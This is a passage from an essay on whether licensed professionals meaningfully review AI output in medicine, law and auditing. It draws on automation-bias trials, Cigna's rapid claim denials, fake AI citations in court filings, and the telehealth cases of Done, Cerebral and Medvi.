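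Finally, Dr. Reyes's refusal has to stand. If the company pays her for each prescription she approves, she loses money whenever she refuses, even if nobody mentions it. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the American Medical Association (AMA) wants the treating physician to direct the use of AI tools. In Dr. Reyes's clinic, the company directs the tool and can also replace her.

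Three arrangements that take less work than review can be mistaken for it. One is signing, which identifies the person to blame. The law can require the signer to check the work first. For example, a lawyer who signs a paper in a federal civil case certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry beforehand, but the signature alone doesn't show whether she did.

Another method is to review a sample of files after the event, which mainly tests the software. A doctor who reads one file in twenty every Friday may well discover within weeks that the interview leaves out blood thinners, and later patients will benefit. But the woman with the bleeding stomach had only a one in twenty chance of being in the sample, and she had already taken the tablets. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) proposed a more thorough review, with meetings as often as weekly to go over the outcomes of all patients whose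 care involved AI recommendations. Utah's prescribing pilots start with review before the event and later move to sampling.

A doctor can also be on call for the software and see only the cases it sends her. This works for errors the software can detect. The software had not detected that it left out a question, so that omission would not have triggered a call.

### What the supervision rules require

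Lawyers have the most explicit guidance on AI. Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed that rule's title from "assistants" to "assistance", which made it easier to apply to software. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the association applied both rules to generative AI and told lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do.

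Under the opinion, the lawyer decides how much to check, depending on the tool and the task. If she tests a program on a sample of a client's contracts before relying on it and finds its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. A comment to another model rule says that a lawyer must control her workload so that she can handle each matter competently, but it sets no numerical limit.

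Audit rules require more paperwork. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, makes one partner responsible for each audit and for supervising the people who work on it, with closer supervision for riskier work. Since 2017 the firm has had to name that partner on a public form. The working papers must show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. A second reviewer who took no part in the audit must approve it before the firm issues its opinion.

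The papers must also record disagreements within the audit team over significant matters. If the partner overrules a junior auditor who thinks a debt is worthless, the next inspector can read about it. Software isn't a member of the team, so the rule doesn't obviously apply when the partner rejects a program's conclusion, or when she accepts one despite disagreeing with it.

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made reviewers' workloads public. Larger firms would have had to report, among other things, how many hours their partners worked. The PCAOB withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it.

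A doctor must meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would do in the same situation. If she delegates a task, she generally has to choose someone competent and supervise them. Some states also limit how many people she can delegate to. Texas, for example, lets a physician in most settings delegate prescribing to no more than seven nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An AI system would not count toward that limit, even though it could write more prescriptions than all seven combined.

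In its 2024 guidance on AI, the Federation of State Medical Boards expects doctors to document their reasons for departing from an AI recommendation and to be able to justify following one. It also treats failure to apply human judgment to AI output as a breach of professional duty. Individual boards don't have to adopt the guidance, and some physicians hesitate to record why they departed from an AI recommendation.

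| | Minimum time per case | Limit on caseload | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: Rules 5.1 and 5.3, Opinion 512 | None | No number, only a duty to keep work manageable | None |
| Auditors of public companies | None | None | Required within the human team |
| Doctors | None | Some states limit human delegates | Recommended by the boards' federation |

None of the three professions sets a minimum time for review, but American law does so, in effect, for one kind of medical review. In the 1980s some laboratories paid staff by the slide to look for cancer cells in cervical smears, and the staff rushed and missed cancers. Congress passed a law in response in 1988, and under the resulting federal rules one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Laboratories must also recheck at least a tenth of the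 smears that their staff read as normal. A legislature could copy these rules almost word for word for the review of an AI's prescriptions, which is similar work because nearly every case is fine and the reviewer is there to catch the rare one that isn't.

### The arithmetic of a quick review

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of its cases wrong, or 20 in every 1,000. A reviewer works 480 minutes a day and can use that time in two ways.

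| | Quick review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 48 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Cases per day | 600 | 96 |
| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 20% | 80% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 cases | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewer's hours per 1,000 cases | 13 | 83 |

The catch rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation. If they are roughly right, slow review takes 70 more hours per 1,000 cases and stops 12 more errors. At $150 an hour, that is $875 per additional error stopped. Most patients would think $875 worth paying to avoid a bleeding stomach, but the company pays for the review and the patient gets the benefit. Unless the company expects to pay for the injury, quick review makes more financial sense for its investors.

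A slow reviewer may also miss errors because she meets one only about every four hours, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for a tool in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the reviewer would encounter about one mistake a week and might miss it because she had stopped expecting any.

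### Trials of doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically serious errors in the suggestions shown to one group. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

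Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined more closely when doctors defer to AI in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Seeing the AI's answers raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

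In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may also have had more convincing sources.

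The result still matters because federal law treats it as a safeguard when software shows its reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 generally exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A lawyer quoted by Law360 thought the medical boards' guidance was in line with that act. But to review a case independently, a doctor needs facts that the software didn't select, so reading a source it picked for her is not enough.

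Earlier experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

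*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is difficult to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. The same review cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made people less accurate than having no advice.

None of these experiments measured how many errors a reviewer catches in 48 seconds, or when the AI errs only once in fifty cases. The doctors in Chanda's study also wrote down their own answer first, which few companies would pay for. The assumed 80% catch rate for slow review may therefore be too high. The 20% for quick review looks plausible, given the inexperienced radiologists' results.

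### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors could reject the flagged claims in batches.

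Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it handled claims for care patients had already received. Both points may be true, but they don't explain how a doctor can judge a claim in 1.2 seconds.

A committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, and patients sued in California, where a federal judge let part of their case go ahead in March 2025. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to deny care as medically unnecessary. Neither that law nor Arizona's newer law on insurers' medical directors sets a minimum time for a review, so a regulator who found another 1.2-second average would still have to argue that it fell short of one.

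A licensed doctor at Cigna had approved every denial. The reporters could show that something was wrong because Cigna's records revealed how little time the doctors had spent. Software that presents cases to a reviewer can easily log that time, so requiring firms to keep the logs and show them to the licensing board would cost very little.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

Lawyers who file AI-written papers without reading them are easier to catch, because the other side usually looks up the cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a fake citation. It held 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill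 (2026), a legal software vendor.

That is nearly 17 times as many in less than a year and a half. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and more people reporting cases. The database also includes litigants without lawyers. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain them.

Fines have often been modest. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were made up. But in July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't an effective deterrent, removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar.

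In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's own AI tool to draft a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Two colleagues signed it without reading it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and each colleague $1,000. A lawyer who bills $500 an hour could lose more than either amount in billings by reading every draft carefully for a month.

According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the New York judge Linda Kevins warned that these mistakes waste the other side's time and money and may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Such mistakes are also about the easiest AI errors to detect, since looking up a case takes a minute or two. It takes a much better reviewer to notice that a motion citing real cases leaves out the client's best argument, and the opposing lawyer won't point out the omission.

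### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. The pilots received much of the blame.

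The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car followed the same pattern. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had apparently been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

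Dr. Reyes could end up in the same position. If she approves 600 cases a day under the assumptions above, she misses nine or ten errors daily, and each could lead to a complaint against her licence. She can't retrain the AI or slow the queue, but her salary may be a cheap way for the company to have someone to blame.

Ignoring the AI wouldn't protect a doctor either. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include using AI, in which case a patient could sue her for overruling a correct recommendation. Medical Economics' earlier article *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls the doctor's position "no-win" because hospitals expect her to rely on systems she can't see into and to answer for everything those systems do.

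Any AI supplier can use a contract to leave final decisions to doctors, however little time they will have to make them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over the death of a patient who had used a screening service for heart abnormalities. The software's developer wasn't liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

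### Matching liability to control

*Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an AMA brief, released on October 29, 2026, that would divide liability according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent or reduce the harm. Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm caused by systems they mostly don't control. The brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one side of a contract agrees to cover the other's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce,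 2026).

These tests fit Dr. Reyes's clinic fairly well. The company chose the AI, saw its error reports and set the pace, so it would carry most of the liability for errors she had no chance to catch. If she had five minutes and the full interview but didn't ask about blood thinners, she would carry the liability.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. The laws would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use, and would require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. Hospitals generally agree that developers should have to monitor their systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

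The AMA represents doctors, and the phrase "as intended" would protect careless ones. If the supplier's instructions tell the doctor to approve each recommendation unless she sees a problem, a doctor who clicks through 600 cases a day is using the product as intended. Better protection would depend on the four requirements. It would cover a doctor who lacked the facts, the time or the power to refuse because the company withheld them, as long as she had objected, but not one who had all three and didn't look.

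The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic explains that each licensed AI company would name a physician as medical director, but she would carry no "per-se professional liability" for the AI's outputs. This would protect her from taking the blame for the AI's errors, but it would also give her much less reason to read its outputs.

Other laws make it harder for companies to shift blame. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

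Even if the patient collects damages from the company that designed the doctor's job, a licensing board could still discipline the doctor for taking it. Utah already forbids prescribing without enough information to identify contraindications, and a doctor who accepts a job at 48 seconds a case has more or less agreed to break that rule. The best reply to Elish is probably that the doctor controls whether she puts her name on the software's work, even though she can't control the software.

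### When the reviewer makes things worse

A doctor's corrections may do harm if the AI is more accurate than she is. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians used a language model. That half scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which AI helped doctors whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

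The figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI alone answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.6% for the doctors who had just seen its answers. The doctors correctly rejected the AI's wrong advice 31 times, but 61 times they started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one.

In the invented example, a reviewer can cancel the benefit of review by making a small share of the AI's correct decisions wrong. With an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, the slow reviewer catches 16 errors per 1,000 cases. If she also spoils one in 61 of the correct decisions, she adds 16 new errors and the patients are no better off. If the AI is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, spoiling about one correct decision in 600 is enough, and few people can stay below that rate over a whole working day.

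This objection is strong when the file contains everything that matters, as it did in the trials, where doctor and AI read the same complete case and nobody could phone the patient. In the naproxen case, the crucial fact wasn't in the file. A doctor who noticed the gap could have asked one question and then accepted or refused the software's choice, without being better than the software at choosing painkillers. Review is most likely to help where the licensee can find out something the AI doesn't know, such as when a new patient takes several other drugs or gives inconsistent answers.

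Requiring a doctor to approve each routine prescription renewal may improve accountability but reduce accuracy somewhat when the patient's record is complete. It could be safer to have her test the system, monitor its results and switch it off when they get worse, although then no licensee would have judged any particular patient's case. A firm can find out which tasks have this tradeoff by logging each time a doctor refuses to approve the software's decision and checking later which of them was right. Auditors already have to keep a similar record of disagreements among humans.

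## Telehealth companies that had licensed prescribers and still failed patients

Telehealth, meaning care by video, phone or message, is the closest thing so far to a test of the AI-operated clinic, because lay companies already ran the software and licensed clinicians signed the prescriptions. Done, a Californian company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) online, showed that a company can get hurried signatures from licensed clinicians without AI. It used short video visits, automatic refill requests and generous pay. In July 2026 a judge sentenced its founder to six years in prison.

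### Prescribing for a patient in another state

A doctor generally needs a licence from the patient's state, so a national company needs clinicians licensed in each of the fifty states. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which more than 40 states have joined, helps doctors get these licences faster, but each state still issues its own and can discipline the holder. A separate compact lets registered nurses work in most states on a single licence, but that licence doesn't cover prescribing by nurse practitioners, who signed many of Done's refills.

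State law also determines whether the clinician must speak to the patient. California requires an appropriate examination before a prescription, but a questionnaire can count as one if the doctor meets the standard of care. Arkansas does not accept an internet questionnaire on its own. So in California, the doctor who prescribed naproxen for the sore shoulder would not break the law merely by prescribing it without meeting the patient.

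Federal law is stricter about controlled substances, drugs with a risk of abuse or dependence. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires at least one in-person examination before a clinician prescribes one over the internet. It is named after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. The act would not affect the invented clinic, because naproxen is not a controlled substance.

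In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lifted the requirement that clinicians examine patients in person before prescribing controlled substances. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yina Elizabeth Cruz* (2024), a criminal charge against a nurse practitioner who worked for Done, lists the conditions that still applied. The prescription needed a legitimate medical purpose, and the clinician had to use a live two-way video link and follow all other federal and state laws.

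The DEA extended this exception four times, most recently through December 31, 2026 (DEA, 2025). On December 2, 2026, it published the permanent replacement, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (DEA, 2026), which requires clinicians to hold a special registration to prescribe controlled substances by telehealth to patients they have never examined in person. The basic registration covers drugs such as Xanax, which treats anxiety. Stimulants such as Adderall require an advanced registration, which is limited to seven specialties, including psychiatry (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Clinicians also pay $55 for each state where they have patients. The current terms last until August 15, 2027, and clinicians who apply by then can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision.

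The DEA's January 2025 proposal, summarized in McDermott Will & Emery's *DEA Releases Telehealth Special Registration Proposal*, included a third registration for telehealth platforms themselves. The final rule omits it, so the DEA can revoke a prescriber's registration but has no telehealth registration to revoke from the company that organized her work. The DEA also dropped a proposed requirement that no more than half of a clinician's prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs come from telehealth.

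### What patients gain from telehealth

Many patients depend on remote prescribing. Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, said that a patient in rural Nevada might otherwise face a six-hour drive to continue treatment (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*). The DEA (2026) also mentions elderly people and patients who have trouble moving around. When Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped its wider telehealth coverage for 41 days in late 2025, telehealth use fell by 40% in some states, according to Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities*.

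The evidence on ordinary telehealth care is mostly reassuring. Gerd Flodgren and colleagues reviewed 93 randomized trials in 2015 and found that heart-failure patients died at similar rates with telehealth and with usual care, and that people with diabetes controlled their blood sugar somewhat better with telehealth. Christopher Jones and colleagues found in 2023 that the odds of a fatal overdose were about a third lower for Medicare patients who received telehealth for opioid addiction during the pandemic. That study was observational, so the patients who used telehealth may have differed in other ways.

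Suspicious billing also seems rare. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general looked at about 742,000 clinicians who had billed Medicare for telehealth and flagged 1,714 of them, about one in 430, as high risk. It is hard to judge the quality of care from billing records, and companies that charge patients a subscription may not appear in them. Still, the figures suggest that video visits themselves were not to blame for what happened at Done.

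### Done Global

Done charged a monthly fee for the diagnosis and treatment of ADHD, so it made more money the longer patients stayed. It spent over $40 million on social media ads. Ruthia He, the founder and chief executive, had no medical training but had final responsibility for approving clinical practices, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025). David Brody, a doctor, was the clinical president. The prescribers worked through an affiliated practice, Done Health, which prosecutors describe as "purportedly owned by Brody". Done Health appears to have been a friendly professional corporation.

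The telehealth company Done limited first appointments to about half the length of a typical psychiatric examination and refused to pay clinicians for follow-up treatment, such as checking how a patient was doing on Adderall.

Each month, software at Done, a telehealth company, generated a message saying that a patient wanted more pills, and a clinician signed a prescription based on that message. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), which reproduces the Justice Department's account of the case, Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Clinicians kept authorizing refills for patients in involuntary psychiatric care and for some who had died.

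Brody himself prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 patients he had never evaluated, an average of about 60 pills each, without opening any of their records. He estimated that each refill took him 30 seconds, so one refill for every patient would have taken about 55 hours.

Done also made it hard for a conscientious clinician to refuse. The company fired or declined to hire clinicians who would not go along with its practices, and it offered a second opinion to patients who complained of being denied Adderall. Clinicians could not discharge a patient from the service. Three mothers testified at the trial that they had tried to warn Done about prescribing to their children and that the company had ignored them.

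In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ruthia He and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. The fraud involved falsely telling insurers that patients had taken urine drug tests and already tried other medicines, and insurers paid out about $12.3 million. The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice, after hearing that she had deleted documents and told employees to use encrypted messaging apps after the company received a subpoena. The court sentenced her to six years and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million.

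Prosecutors also charged lower-ranking people, including another executive, a doctor in Texas and two nurse practitioners, one of whom was Cruz, according to California Insider's *4 More Charged in Connection With Alleged Adderall Prescription Scheme*. Several former executives and clinicians have pleaded guilty, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Former Done Global CEO, Clinical President Sentenced* (2026). In December 2025, a grand jury indicted the company and a Florida practice called Mindful Mental Wellness. The charges against the two firms are allegations, unlike the verdicts against Ruthia He and Brody.

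The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* calls the Done prosecution the first to charge telehealth executives with drug trafficking over how their platform worked. The charge was possible because Done prescribed a controlled substance. Under federal rules, a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. Otherwise, the people behind the prescription can be treated much like any other drug dealers, whether or not they have a medical licence. Prosecutors could not have brought a trafficking charge if Done had signed prescriptions every 30 seconds for naproxen, which is not a controlled substance.

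### Cerebral

Cerebral offered online therapy and psychiatric medication to hundreds of thousands of patients. It had a separate medical practice, Cerebral Medical Group, which contracted with the clinicians. In March 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the clinicians felt pressure to prescribe stimulants after a 30-minute evaluation, which they thought was too short to diagnose ADHD properly. The next month Matthew Truebe, a former executive, alleged in a lawsuit that Cerebral planned to prescribe stimulants to all of its ADHD patients because patients who were prescribed them stayed with the company longer.

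Truebe's claim was only an allegation, but Cerebral later admitted to part of the pattern. According to Arnall Golden Gregory, it acknowledged setting targets for prescription rates and using incentives to raise those rates. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Telehealth company to pay $3.6M for encouraging distribution of controlled substances* dates the measures from February 2021 to October 2022. A target like this affects clinicians even if nobody tells them how to treat a particular patient. For example, if a company expects prescriptions for 90% of patients, a clinician who has just declined to prescribe to two in a row has a reason to be less careful with the third.

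On November 1, 2024, Cerebral signed a non-prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors in Brooklyn that spared it criminal charges as long as it kept to the terms (Justice Department, 2024). It forfeited $3.65 million. It also owed a $2.92 million fine, but prosecutors accepted that it could not currently pay, according to TechTarget's *Pushing ADHD telehealth prescriptions costs Cerebral millions*. Cerebral had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors during the pandemic.

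Prosecutors treated Cerebral much more leniently than Done. This may be partly because Cerebral announced in May 2022 that it would stop prescribing most controlled substances, whereas Done's founder, Ruthia He, set up another practice to keep supplying the pills and obstructed the investigation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already settled a separate case with Cerebral in 2024, over sharing patients' private information and making subscriptions hard to cancel. The company agreed to pay more than $7 million, including about $5.1 million for refunds, and to stop using health information for most advertising. The Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* reports that the government also sued Cerebral's founder, Kyle Robertson, whom the settlement did not cover. The FTC's order did not prohibit the company from setting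 prescribing targets for its clinicians.

### Who acted first

| | Cerebral | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct under way | February 2021 | March 2021 at the latest, according to the charge against Cruz |
| Press reports of pressure to prescribe | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| CVS and Walmart stop filling prescriptions for controlled drugs | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| First known federal step | Subpoena in May 2022 | Agents stop Ruthia He on her way to the airport in February 2023 |
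| First major result | Agreement in November 2024 | Convictions of the two executives in November 2025 |

Journalists first made the problem public, relying on people who worked at the companies. Pharmacies were the first to stop dispensing the pills. MindSite News' *As Mental Health Startup Cerebral Staggers, ADHD Patients Scramble for Meds* (2022) reports that CVS and Walmart had been blocking or delaying some of Cerebral's prescriptions even before they refused them all. Prosecutors reached an agreement with Cerebral 32 months after the press reports of March 2022 and convicted Done's executives 44 months after those reports.

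State licensing boards hardly appear in this history. The IRS credits only federal agencies with investigating Done, although every prescriber there needed a state licence.

Pharmacies were well placed to act. A pharmacist who fills a prescription for a controlled substance shares responsibility for making sure it is proper, and she can lose her own licence. A chain also sees prescriptions from many clinicians in many states, so it can notice that one company's patients nearly all get the same drug. In 2022 CVS and Walmart, neither of which depended on Done for much of its income, decided to stop filling prescriptions for controlled substances from Cerebral and Done. CVS told Fierce Healthcare that it had been unable to resolve its concerns about the two companies (*CVS will stop filling Cerebral, Done Health prescriptions for controlled drugs*, 2022), and Walmart told Reuters that it had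 made its decision after an audit (*Walmart, CVS to halt filling prescriptions for controlled substances by Cerebral, Done*, 2022).

A pharmacy can only block a company it recognizes. According to the IRS, internal documents showed that Ruthia He created Mindful Mental Wellness specifically to get around pharmacies' blocks. Blocks are also hard on patients who need the drug. Dixie Cochrane, a Cerebral patient with ADHD, told MindSite News that people the service had helped might now have to stop their medication abruptly. A doctor who had examined each patient could have told which patients needed the drug, but a pharmacy mostly can't.

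### Medvi and the rented clinician network

Done and Cerebral had large staffs, while Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs, had two full-time employees when *The New York Times* profiled it in April 2026. They were its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother Elliot. Medvi made $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026). The *Times* had access to the company's accounts.

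Drug Discovery and Development reports that Medvi's founder built the company using ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, including image and video generators. He also hired contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, the pharmacies and the shipping. So the AI seems to have replaced marketers and programmers, while licensed clinicians still wrote the prescriptions. The new element was that the seller could hire those clinicians through an outside service, much as it might rent computers.

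| Part of the service | Who provided it | Who can act if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, website and advertising | Medvi, with outside marketers | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FTC and state attorneys general |
| Access to doctors and pharmacies | CareValidate and OpenLoop | Mostly state attorneys general and the FTC |
| Prescription | Clinicians whom the partners arranged | The licensing board in the patient's state |
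| Drug | Pharmacies whom the partners arranged | State pharmacy boards and the FDA |

Customers dealt with Medvi's brand, but legally they were patients of a clinician whom Medvi did not employ. Networks like OpenLoop usually engage clinicians through a friendly professional corporation. If a clinician prescribed carelessly, the licensing board could discipline her, but Medvi could switch to another clinician the same day.

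The best-known complaint about Medvi concerns its marketing. In February 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter about a website selling compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not approve. According to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*, the agency objected that the site presented Medvi as the maker of the drugs and equated them with approved brands. Medvi responded that the letter was for an affiliate marketing agency that used outdated content and a similar web address. A warning letter states the agency's view and is not a court's finding. In June, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* that the FDA had also sent letters to more than two dozen telehealth companies over compounded weight-loss drugs.

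Other accusations are about patients' data. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* says that customers could see other people's records by changing a digit in a web link, and that OpenLoop had a breach affecting 1.6 million patient records. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes lawsuits that connect Medvi, OpenLoop and a network of affiliate marketers, but these claims are allegations too. None of this shows that Medvi's prescribers gave worse care than other doctors, and grouping the company with Done would be unfair on the present evidence.

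Even if Medvi's response to the FDA is entirely accurate, it shows a weakness of the structure. When one company sells the drug, another advertises it and a third finds the doctor, each can truthfully say that somebody else was responsible for the part that went wrong.

A hypothetical case shows how a seller with the same structure could harm a patient. A woman asks the chatbot on the seller's website whether she can take a weight-loss drug after an attack of pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. It gives her a vague answer and a link to the medical form, where she skips the question about past illnesses. The clinician sees nothing worrying on the form, and the pharmacist sees a valid prescription. The seller's server has a record of the chat in which she mentioned her pancreatitis, but no licensed professional reads it.

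### Gaps that AI widens and gaps it could narrow

Paying clinicians per prescription is the most obvious gap in licensure as a check, and AI makes it worse. If a company pays $5 per prescription, a clinician who spends five minutes on each case earns $60 an hour. If software writes the notes and the justification and she signs every 30 seconds, she earns $600. The telehealth company Done created this incentive without a language model, but its prescribers had to ignore an empty file. An AI system can fill the file with plausible reasons, which makes a quick signature feel more respectable.

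Boards also have trouble spotting a problem that is spread thinly across the country. A company might have 50,000 patients, 1,000 in each state, and software that picks the wrong drug for 1% of them. If one in ten of those 500 patients complains, each state's board gets a single complaint, which it will probably treat as one clinician's mistake. An AI system will repeat the same mistake in all fifty states until somebody changes it, whereas human prescribers make different mistakes from one another.

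The same uniformity would make the error easy to find for anyone who could search all 50,000 patients' records. An auditor could find out in minutes how many people on blood thinners had received naproxen. That search could take months if a few hundred clinicians had each kept notes in their own way.

Licensing boards' lack of authority over platforms matters more as software does more of the medical work. At Done, the company set the length of visits and clinicians made the diagnoses, however badly. In an AI-operated clinic, the company's software would also propose the diagnoses. Better records would not give a board authority over the company, although they could help an attorney general identify whom to sue.

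AI could also remove the people who report problems. Journalists learned about Cerebral from its clinicians. At Done, clinical leaders had warned the executives of legal consequences, and those warnings helped prosecutors prove that the executives knew what they were doing. Prosecutors need such proof because the Supreme Court held in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) that a prescriber is guilty of illegal distribution only if she knew or intended that her prescriptions were unauthorized. A company with two employees and a rented network has few people who could warn the boss, and hardly any who would see enough to know a warning was needed.

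Complete logs could replace some of that testimony. They would have to include what the patient and her family told the company, the software's instructions and every change to them, its recommendation, how long the clinician spent on the case, and whether a pharmacy refused the prescription. An instruction never to discharge a patient would then be in writing, with a date. A simple search would find refills for dead patients and signatures every 30 seconds. In the invented case of the woman with pancreatitis, software could compare her chat with her form and hold the order until a clinician had phoned her.

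Someone outside the company must also have a copy of its records, because Ruthia He, the founder of the telehealth company Done, deleted documents when investigators came. The DEA's new rule will create some outside records, but pharmacies have until January 2028 to start reporting data on special-registration prescriptions, and prescribers have until January 2032. The rule covers only controlled substances, so it will produce no reports on naproxen or weight-loss drugs.

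## Who punishes violations, and how often

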